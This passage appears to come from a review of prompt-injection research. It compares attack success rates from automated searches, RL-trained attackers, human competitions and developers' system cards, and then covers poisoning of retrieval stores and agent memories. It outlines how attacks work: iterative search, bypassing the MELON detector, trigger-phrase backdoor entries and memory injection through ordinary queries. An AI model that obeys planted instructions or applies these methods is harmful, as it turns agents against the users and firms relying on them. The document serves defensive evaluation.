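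Competitions are expensive, so researchers also automate attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used automated attacks and a human competition to retest 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the other two address users who try to obtain forbidden content.

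Their main automated attack on agents is a search with four repeated steps. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes eight new versions of the planted text after reading some earlier attempts. The software tries each version on the agent, and another model scores from 1 to 10 how close it came to the attacker's goal. The software then selects promising versions and updates the pool from which the next round starts. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares it with AgentDojo's standard template:

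| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

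Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. The next four defences are filters meant to detect injections. The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly that tests with fixed attacks can underestimate vulnerability, because the template never worked but a search succeeded in most scenarios.

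Some of the gap between the template and search columns is due to the number of tries. The search succeeds in a scenario if any of up to 800 texts works, while the template is a single text. In the scenarios where it succeeded against the undefended models, however, the search needed a median of 13 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini, far fewer than 800.

Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% (from about 60 scenarios to 38). The search's results vary a lot between runs, so part of this drop may be luck, though probably not all of it. PIGuard also resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's benign utility from 74% to 39%.

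The results for MELON, the last defence in the table, illustrate the two meanings of "adaptive". MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The search reached an ASR of 76% against an agent on the open model Llama 3.3 70B without any information about this mechanism. When the attacker had a full description of it, it found texts that took effect only in the first run, and the ASR rose to 95%.

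None of the 12 defences makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this kind because planted text cannot change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that these defences suit only some tasks and reduce utility. Their results are strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore bad instructions, but do not cover defences that restrict what the agent can do after it reads such instructions.

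More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' competition, which allowed a comparison with the search in 29 scenarios. Together the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, but this comparison counts hundreds of people as one attacker. Of the three participants who attempted every scenario, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

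### Attackers that learn

A search starts over for each scenario. Researchers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model produces many candidates, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attacker, RL-Hammer, and *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduced another, AutoInject.

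Both use a method that compares each candidate with others from the same batch. If a candidate's reward is R, the training signal is

A = (R − mean of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely. But almost every early attempt against a robust agent fails, so if the reward is 1 for a hijack and 0 otherwise, every candidate in the batch gets 0 and the attacker has nothing to learn from. RL-Hammer addresses this by training against an easier model at the same time. AutoInject asks another language model whether the new text or the best one so far seems more likely to work, and adds that judgment to the reward so that the attacker can also learn from failed attempts.

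AutoInject's attacker is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that can make up to 260 queries for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, it raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23.6% for the best template to 58.0%, and against GPT-5-nano from 1.6% to 11.5%. In the main experiments, the attacker also learned whether the user's task had succeeded, which an outsider would rarely know.

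Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also ran the attack on the banking tasks without the training or the comparison, so the small model just wrote many candidates. The success rate fell from 97.7% to 90.5% against GPT-4.1-nano and from 36.6% to 17.4% against the more robust GPT-5-nano. The training and comparison added little against the weaker model but roughly doubled the success rate against the stronger one.

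The security company Promptfoo lists an attack success rate of 98% for RL-Hammer against GPT-4o in its catalogue of published attacks (*RL-Hammer Autonomous Jailbreak*). *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one InjecAgent case in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ignored the benchmark's original text but obeyed the text that RL-Hammer produced after 20 rounds of training. A version the researchers had hardened resisted both.

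An attacker can also train on one model and attack another. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano, then tested their texts on other models, keeping the attacker's goal fixed. AutoInject's texts succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and RL-Hammer's 23%, but neither reached 8% against any of the other three models. In a second test, on eight pairs from all four suites, AutoInject's texts succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These uneven results make it hard to predict how well an attacker without access to the target model would do.

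The measured ASR depends heavily on which attack is used. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared its own automated attack with four earlier ones, including RL-Hammer, and allowed each the same number of runs against the target. Without a defence, its attack had an ASR of 52.4%, while the best of the others reached 23.1%. With a defence called DataFilter, the figures were 33.4% and 5.7%. A developer who had tested DataFilter only with the earlier attacks would have underestimated the ASR by a factor of about six.

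### Thousands of successes from a few ideas

Developers collect successful attacks and train their models to resist them. He and colleagues tested the assumption that a larger collection gives better protection. They ran two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith (Yin and colleagues, 2026), on 560 tasks against the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

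The researchers then used each collection to harden the model by reinforcement learning, and tested the resulting models with three attacks not used in training. The model trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse: its highest ASR across the three attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a report for Help Net Security, notes that these percentages are 19 and 11 cases out of 40, and that the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method. But apart from the gap between 19 and 11, the differences were only one or two cases, and they went in both directions. The experiment is decent evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help,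 but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues' explanation is that a trained attacker finds a trick that works and keeps rewording it. Both attackers have features that encourage variety, but those features measure variety by differences in wording. According to He and colleagues, Wen's team had already reported that RL-Hammer could earn its reward for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

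To check whether differently worded attacks repeated the same ideas, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful text redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from another source. The score should have kept rising if the collection kept gaining new ideas. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. The score depends on a language model's judgment and a single set of outside attacks, but the result supports the explanation.

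Human attackers also reuse their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the 2026 competition's data, so a text with one changed character counted as new. Among the 2,679 attacks they reran, a group of 63 almost identical ones came from a single participant. Together, these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

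The 8,648 successes therefore represent fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. Repetition also makes the rates look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, and they appear to have calculated it as if every attempt were independent. If a few prolific participants had not taken part, the rate could easily have fallen outside that range. The number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is less affected by repetition, because repeating a successful attack in the same scenario does not increase it.

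In Nasr and colleagues' prize competition, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, with a bonus for the shortest one in each challenge, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to resubmit it in shorter forms. This may explain why 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted.

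### What success and failure prove

A successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable under the conditions of the test. More time, money or skill could only increase the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds, so the measured share is a lower bound on what a determined attacker with the same access could achieve. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is not a lower bound, because beginners and careless repetition can reduce it.

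Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, which seems to contradict this, but they are comparing the participants with typical real attackers. Those attackers can't read the user's conversation or see which tools the agent has used, so they would probably do worse. The bound isn't strict, though, because some real attackers can work over several turns, and an expert with a large financial motive might put in more effort than someone competing for a share of $40,000.

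Incentives and skill also affect comparisons between models. Prizes for the number of successes would normally draw people to the easiest targets. Hiding the models' names reduced this problem in 2026, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. But participants could still switch away from a model they kept failing to break, and when an attack was discovered late, there was less time to try it on other targets.

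A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, as the results for Meta-SecAlign-70B show. Meta's researchers trained this open model to resist prompt injection. In Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's test, five of six templates never succeeded against it and the sixth had a 3% success rate, while AutoInject reached 22%. Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. The first test was harder, since it used a small selection of the most difficult AgentDojo tasks. The search also had about three times as many queries, a much more capable model to write its texts, and access to everything the agent wrote. From the first test alone, a reader might have concluded that most attacks on this model fail.

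The same caution applies to the defence that He and colleagues built from more varied attacks. Attackers with about 250 attempts per case succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases on any of the three models tested this way, a far lower rate than against most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. But when He and colleagues compared the two collections, they used a model with only four billion parameters to rewrite the attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. If He and colleagues also used the small model to test their defence, a stronger attacker might succeed in considerably more than 10% of cases.

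## Figures that developers publish about their own models

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model before release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards now include attack success rates for prompt injection. Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, because they can switch off their safeguards and see which of their models answered each request. But they also choose which tests to run and publish, and they may have trained the model against the same attacker used to test it.

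The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3. In November, Anthropic released an upgrade, Fable 5.2, whose card has its own section on prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the whole card, including that section.

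### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic gives separate results for agents that write code, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that browse the web. The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. The browser attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

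Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of probes, which inspect each tool result for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt, with the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded in brackets:

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
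|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |
| Coding, newer attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) |
| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |

Against the newer coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios when given 200 tries. The probes therefore help much more against a single attempt than against repeated ones. Anthropic points out that a real attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get caught.

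The browser result looks best, since none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Even if the 110 scenarios are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to about 3%. More importantly, nobody rewrote these attacks to get past auto mode, so the result has the same weakness as any benchmark that replays fixed attacks. The figure without safeguards describes a setup customers never use, because Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes.

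### A stronger attacker in the same scenarios

Gray Swan built the newer coding attacker by training Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The models, the 40 scenarios and the 200 attempts stayed the same, so the difference between the columns below comes from the attacker. All the models reasoned before acting, and the probes were off:

| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
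| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5's hijacking rate rose 34-fold with the newer attacker. Opus 5 had looked over three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but was hijacked more often than Fable 5.1 by the newer one.

Anthropic calls the newer test a stress test with a highly permissive threat model, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is scored on. That is a good reason not to read 90.93% as the risk in ordinary use, but it also applies to the older attacker. Anthropic plans to use the newer attacker as its main coding test.

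How much the probes helped also depended on the model. They cut Opus 5's rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Sonnet 5's only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 tend not to look like injections, so the probes would miss them too.

### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1 has other classifiers that screen for requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When one blocks a request, an earlier model can answer instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8 in these tests. Anthropic left this fallback on throughout, and it greatly affected the coding results.

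With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. None of the 369 attacks that Fable 5.1 answered itself succeeded. With the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 attacks that Fable 5.1 answered itself succeeded, so every success was against Opus 4.8, which implies that the attacker hijacked it about 89% of the time.

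The classifier determined which attacks reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so the results don't show that the model alone is almost immune. Running Fable 5.1 on all the attacks with the classifier off would show whether it is, but Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on as a security measure.

For a firm that uses the product, the overall rate matters more than the rate for Fable 5.1 alone. A safeguard against malicious users appears to have made honest users more vulnerable to injection, at least in coding. In the browser test without safeguards, fallbacks made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 that succeeded. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

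### Following Anthropic's figures from card to card

Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and connected tools such as email. The usual figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

In July 2026, The Decoder reported attack success rates from the Opus 5 card of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In the September card, the rates were higher for both Fable 5 (6.5%) and Opus 5 (4.8%). Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed which models it included because models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on attacks from that competition. The September figures also include fallbacks, where an older model answered instead. Fallbacks probably don't explain the rise for Fable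 5, since attacks succeeded slightly less often per attempt when an older model answered (1.13%) than when Fable 5 did (1.43%).

Models can therefore be compared only within one card. In the September card, Fable 5.1 has a rate of 1.0%, about a fifth of Opus 5's 4.8%. Comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's July figure of 2.0% would make the improvement look much smaller.

The coding figures are harder to follow. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the June card, lists attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. By September, Fable 5's rate with the older attacker was 9.70%. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's higher success rate than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 almost entirely to its fallback to Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of its requests. But if Opus 4.8's rate was still 2.09%, the fallback could not have produced 9.70%, so the attacker, the scenarios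 or the settings must also have changed. Anthropic also corrected an error in earlier cards, in which runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the newer models to reason.

Computer use provides better evidence of progress. VentureBeat reported from the February card that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and no safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the September test also had 14 scenarios, so they may well be the same ones. In September, Shade succeeded in one of the 14 against Opus 5 with reasoning on, and in two against Fable 5.1.

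The fall from 11 scenarios to one or two is too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear how far it would hold against a different attacker. The coding test had also looked solved in February, when none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. Anthropic has not reported a computer-use test with an attacker as strong as the new one in the coding test.

A model can also improve on the attack surfaces that are tested and get worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that it became more vulnerable to malicious text that users paste in. Such text arrives in the user's own message, so a test that plants instructions only in web pages or tool results would miss the problem.

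### OpenAI's attacker and an outside benchmark

OpenAI measures the share of attacks that its models withstand. With GPT-6 Astra, this share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% for indirect injections, so the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The share for direct injections was 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the previous model also resisted direct attacks better than those arriving through tools.

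The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra may have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce in particular. For its tests of users seeking forbidden content, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for its injection tests. The rate is also an average over single queries, so it doesn't show in how many scenarios an attacker would eventually succeed by trying repeatedly. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them, which is sensible but makes long-term trends harder to follow.

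Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful check, because OpenAI did not write the attacks. Astra's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but a threefold one. The different units explain little of the gap with OpenAI's own result. Rearranging the formula for repeated attempts gives the success rate per attempt:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/15)

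where P is the rate within 15 attempts. The result is about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still a ratio of only three or four. The calculation is rough because scenarios differ, but it suggests that Astra improved more against the attacker used in its training than against other people's attacks.

The two companies used almost the same version of this benchmark: Anthropic's had 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810. The attack success rate was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 without its injection probes and 8.5% for OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards on. Leaving out the probes could only have raised Fable 5.1's rate, so it is probably more robust than Astra against these attacks.

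Among other developers' models, the lowest figure in Anthropic's card is 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the rest are between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public interfaces, which may have included extra safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred.

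### Instructions from other agents

None of the injection tests in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card uses instructions from another agent. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the card that its automated audit of the model's behaviour has relatively thin coverage of situations with several agents.

In OpenAI's one relevant test, an agent works on a browsing task without internet access but can reach a simulated message board. The board already contains messages encouraging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

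OpenAI's staff revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour. If they used Sol to check their revisions, Sol's rate is inflated and the comparison makes Astra look better than it should. The messages also come from strangers rather than the agent's own sub-agents, so the test is closer to an ordinary indirect injection than to an inter-agent trust exploit. OpenAI states that it did not measure communication between agents working for the same user in its coding tool, Codex, although it had noticed such communication.

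### Checks from outside

Gray Swan is a separate company, but it works with the developers whose models it tests. The cards give success rates but not the attacks used, so other researchers can't repeat the Shade or GPT-Red tests. They can only run their own, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did with AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Fable 5's low rate on those attacks is consistent with a robust model, but it can't be used to check Shade's 86.87%.

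The security company Reco compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong with an injected instruction and declined it, whereas Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of all cases and 52% of the prompt injection cases. The empty responses may have come from Anthropic's blocking classifiers rather than the model.

An agent that returns an empty response protects the user from the attacker but leaves the user's task undone. Anthropic's injection results don't include benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack, so they don't show how much ordinary work the probes and auto mode interrupt.

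## Experiments on poisoned retrieval and memory

Most of the tests described so far put the planted text in something the agent had just opened or was about to open. Agents also read from document stores and long-term memories, which can hold millions of entries. A model can read only a few entries at a time, so a search step selects them, and a planted entry has no effect unless the search returns it. Some well-known figures look alarming mainly because the experiment made the planted entry easy to retrieve.

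### How the search picks passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, an embedding model converts each passage in the store into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings. The software converts the user's query the same way, scores every passage by how close its embedding is to the query's, and puts the k highest-scoring passages into the language model's input.

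Suppose the firm from the mailbox example gives its assistant a store of office documents and sets k = 3. An employee asks who may book the meeting room, and the best legitimate passages score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. A planted passage that scores 0.70 comes third, so the model reads it. If the firm then adds a new booking policy that scores 0.77, the planted passage drops to fourth and the model doesn't read it.

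Suppose employees ask 100 questions about rooms. The search ranks the planted passage in the top three for 20 of them, and the model obeys it in 16 of those 20 cases. If the experimenter leaves retrieval to the software, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 16%. If the experimenter guarantees retrieval, for example by pasting the passage into the input, the measured ASR is about 80% with the same model and text. If employees also ask 900 questions on other subjects, for which the search never returns the passage, the ASR over all 1,000 questions is 1.6%.

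### Planting a false answer

Researchers use the term "retrieval attack" for three things. An attacker can plant a false statement so that the model answers a particular question wrongly, or an entry that takes effect only when a query contains a chosen phrase, called a trigger. An attacker can also put an ordinary injected instruction in a document that the search is likely to return. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this third kind of attack on 18 models, and 83.3% of them obeyed the instruction.

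A false statement in retrieved text works even on a model that never follows injected instructions, because the developer wants the model to answer from that text. A model's resistance to prompt injection is therefore little reason to expect it to resist false statements.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the false-answer attack on models from 2023 and earlier. For each target question, the attacker could add five passages to a store of 2.7 to 8.8 million, but couldn't read the store or query the model. In the harder of two settings, the attacker also knew nothing about the embedding model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to between 91% and 99% of the target questions, depending on the dataset.

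The planted passages had two parts: a copy of the question, to attract the search, and a short false passage, to mislead the model. Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone, and an injected instruction to give the false answer. These are the results for the smallest store:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
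| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |
| Instruction containing the question | 73% | 62% |

The first text almost never changed the answer, but it would have looked like the best attack if only retrieval had been measured. The instruction did worse than the false passage partly because the search returned it less often. On another dataset, where the search returned both almost every time, the instruction's success rate was 93% and the false passage's was 99%.

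The attacker's share of the search results matters much more than their share of the store. Five passages are only about 0.0002% of the smallest store, but the software retrieved five passages per question, so the planted ones could be everything the model read about the subject. When only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the ASR was 48%, and with three it was 84%. Retrieving more passages reduces the attacker's share of the results, though the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one dataset when the software retrieved 50. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

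The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* also knew the exact wording of the user's question. The attack still usually succeeded when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, though the ASR fell from 97% to 87% on the smallest store and from 91% to 79% on the largest. The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any response that contained the false answer, including one that called it true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct answer. When people checked the responses instead, the ASR for GPT-4 was 92% rather than 97%.

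Users whose questions the attacker had not targeted would have noticed little. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions, the search returned a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

The attack succeeded much less often against an agent that could search several times before answering. Its ASR on the three datasets was 72%, 58% and 52%, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% against the simpler system. The agent writes its own search queries, which may not resemble the question the attacker copied.

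### Planting an entry with a trigger

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested planted entries that stay inactive until a query contains a trigger. They targeted a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles health records. All three retrieve entries from a memory or document store and use them as examples or evidence. A planted example might show the driving agent responding to a traffic situation with a sudden stop.

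The researchers choose a trigger phrase that makes the agent almost certain to retrieve the planted entries. If embeddings are positions on a map, ordinary queries cluster in certain areas. The researchers' software searches for a phrase that moves any query containing it to an empty part of the map, close to other such queries. The planted entries also contain the phrase, so they lie in the same area, where few legitimate entries compete with them. The software also selects for phrases that read naturally and lead the model to the attacker's chosen action. Queries without the phrase stay where they were, so the agent should treat them as before.

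This attacker needs more access than the one in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker can write to the store and inspect the embedding model, although the triggers also worked fairly well on embedding models they were not designed for. The user's query must also contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues added it to the queries themselves, so their success rates assume that the attacker has a way to do the same.

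The attacker planted 20 entries in a store of about 23,000, 4 in one of about 10,000 and 2 in one of about 700. The paper's abstract gives the poisoned share as below 0.1%, but 2 out of 700 is about 0.3%. The smallest store belonged to the health-records agent and originally had only four entries. Chen and colleagues enlarged it because nearly every attack they tried, including older and weaker ones, succeeded against so few.

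On average, the search returned only planted entries in 81.2% of tests. In those tests, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of harmful outcomes. Accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by an average of only 0.74 percentage points.

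Even the end-to-end success rate of 62.6% may be too high. Planted entries filled the search results in 81.2% of tests and led to the attacker's chosen action in 59.4% of those. If the harm came only from tests where both happened, the rate should be about 48%. The gap is much larger for some agents. With one version of the health-records agent, built on Llama 3, the search returned only planted entries in 96.7% of tests and the agent chose the attacker's action in 7.7% of those, but the end-to-end success rate was 68.9%.

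The results for BadChain, a weaker attack in the same comparison, suggest an explanation. Against a question-answering agent on Llama 3, BadChain filled the search results with planted entries in only 1.2% of tests, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. The agent's accuracy was only 51% without any attack, so many of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes. Others may have come from partly poisoned search results. Counting the same outcomes in an agent with a clean store could have separated the two, but the main results include no such control. AgentPoison reached 72.5% against this agent, so it clearly had some effect, but probably a smaller one than that figure suggests.

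*TrojanRAG* (2024) also plants backdoors through retrieval and leaves normal queries largely unaffected. Because both attacks have little effect on normal queries, a firm can't expect to discover the poisoning from a drop in the quality of its agent's work.

### Poisoning a memory by using it

Many agents save a record of each task they perform and retrieve similar records as examples for later tasks. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could poison such a memory without write access. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account and a memory that all users share.

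In one version, the attacker asks a health-records agent about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B instead and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the query, shortening the claim each time, and the agent keeps looking up B because it follows its earlier records. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may retrieve that record and copy its reasoning.

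In tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents for health records, web shopping and general questions, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the malicious reasoning that the attacker wanted in memory. Later, 76.8% of other users' queries about the victim led to the same reasoning. The first figure measures only what goes into memory, not how often searches later returned those records, though it is sometimes quoted as the attack's success rate. On queries that did not concern the victim, average performance fell by less than two points on three datasets and by ten on the fourth.

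The memories in these tests were small. The health-records agent began with four legitimate records, and the other agents began with none. During the attack, other users sent 30 or 50 queries, none of them about the victim. The attacker sent the health-records agent 15 queries for each victim, so at least a fifth of that agent's final memory came from the attacker.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate queries. When it rose from 25 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it barely changed for web shopping. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and similar, so legitimate records about other patients are retrieved instead of the malicious ones. The number of entries in a memory is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists attack, which depends on how closely the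 legitimate entries resemble the victim's query.

### Retests with fuller memories

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent that already had six legitimate records in memory, four of them general health queries and two about the victim. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

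The drop is large for only six records, since MINJA had often succeeded in memories with more than 50. The two records about the victim probably explain it, because Dong and colleagues' legitimate users never asked about the victim. The attacker in the retest also sent only two queries instead of 15, but doubling that number had little effect. The agent selected records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it favoured records worded like the doctor's question. Sunil and colleagues expected the attack to work more often if the agent retrieved more than three records at a time, because a malicious one would then be more likely to reach the model. The retest used one pair of patients and two older models, so it shows that a few relevant records can defeat this attack but not how often they would.

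Other work from 2026 examines how malicious entries get into memory. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that many memory systems choose what to save, and may discard a crude malicious entry or split it into harmless pieces. It proposes an attack designed to survive this filtering and splitting. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticises an earlier attack because it needs the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit.

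Chu found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions among 116 papers published up to April 2026. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one, which joins AgentDojo's 97 honest tasks into runs of 3 to 60 sessions. The attacker only adds text to one tool result in the first session, which is much more realistic than an attacker who can write to the memory store. The agent starts each session with a fresh input. Its changes to the simulated services carry over, but the planted text can affect later sessions only through memory.

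Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the systems stored at least part of a simple planted text in about 98% or more of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The search then returned the text in 33% of later tasks with Graphiti and in 90% with A-MEM. When the model read the text, it carried out the attacker's goal 14% to 24% of the time, which gives an attack success rate of 8% to 21% over all later tasks.

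Here, multiplying the rates gives the measured ASR for every system. For A-MEM, 89.8% × 23.4% is 21.0%. The agents therefore almost never carried out the attacker's goal unless the search had returned the planted text, which makes these figures easier to trust than the end-to-end rates in *AgentPoison*.

Yang and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the text for each memory system, using feedback from practice tasks outside the benchmark. The ASR over later tasks rose to 44% for A-MEM and 46% for Letta, but only to 9% for Graphiti. With Graphiti, the rewritten text succeeded less often in the session where the agent first read it, falling from 23% to 4%. But the share of runs with at least one later success rose from 25% to 30%, an increase that a single-session test would have missed.

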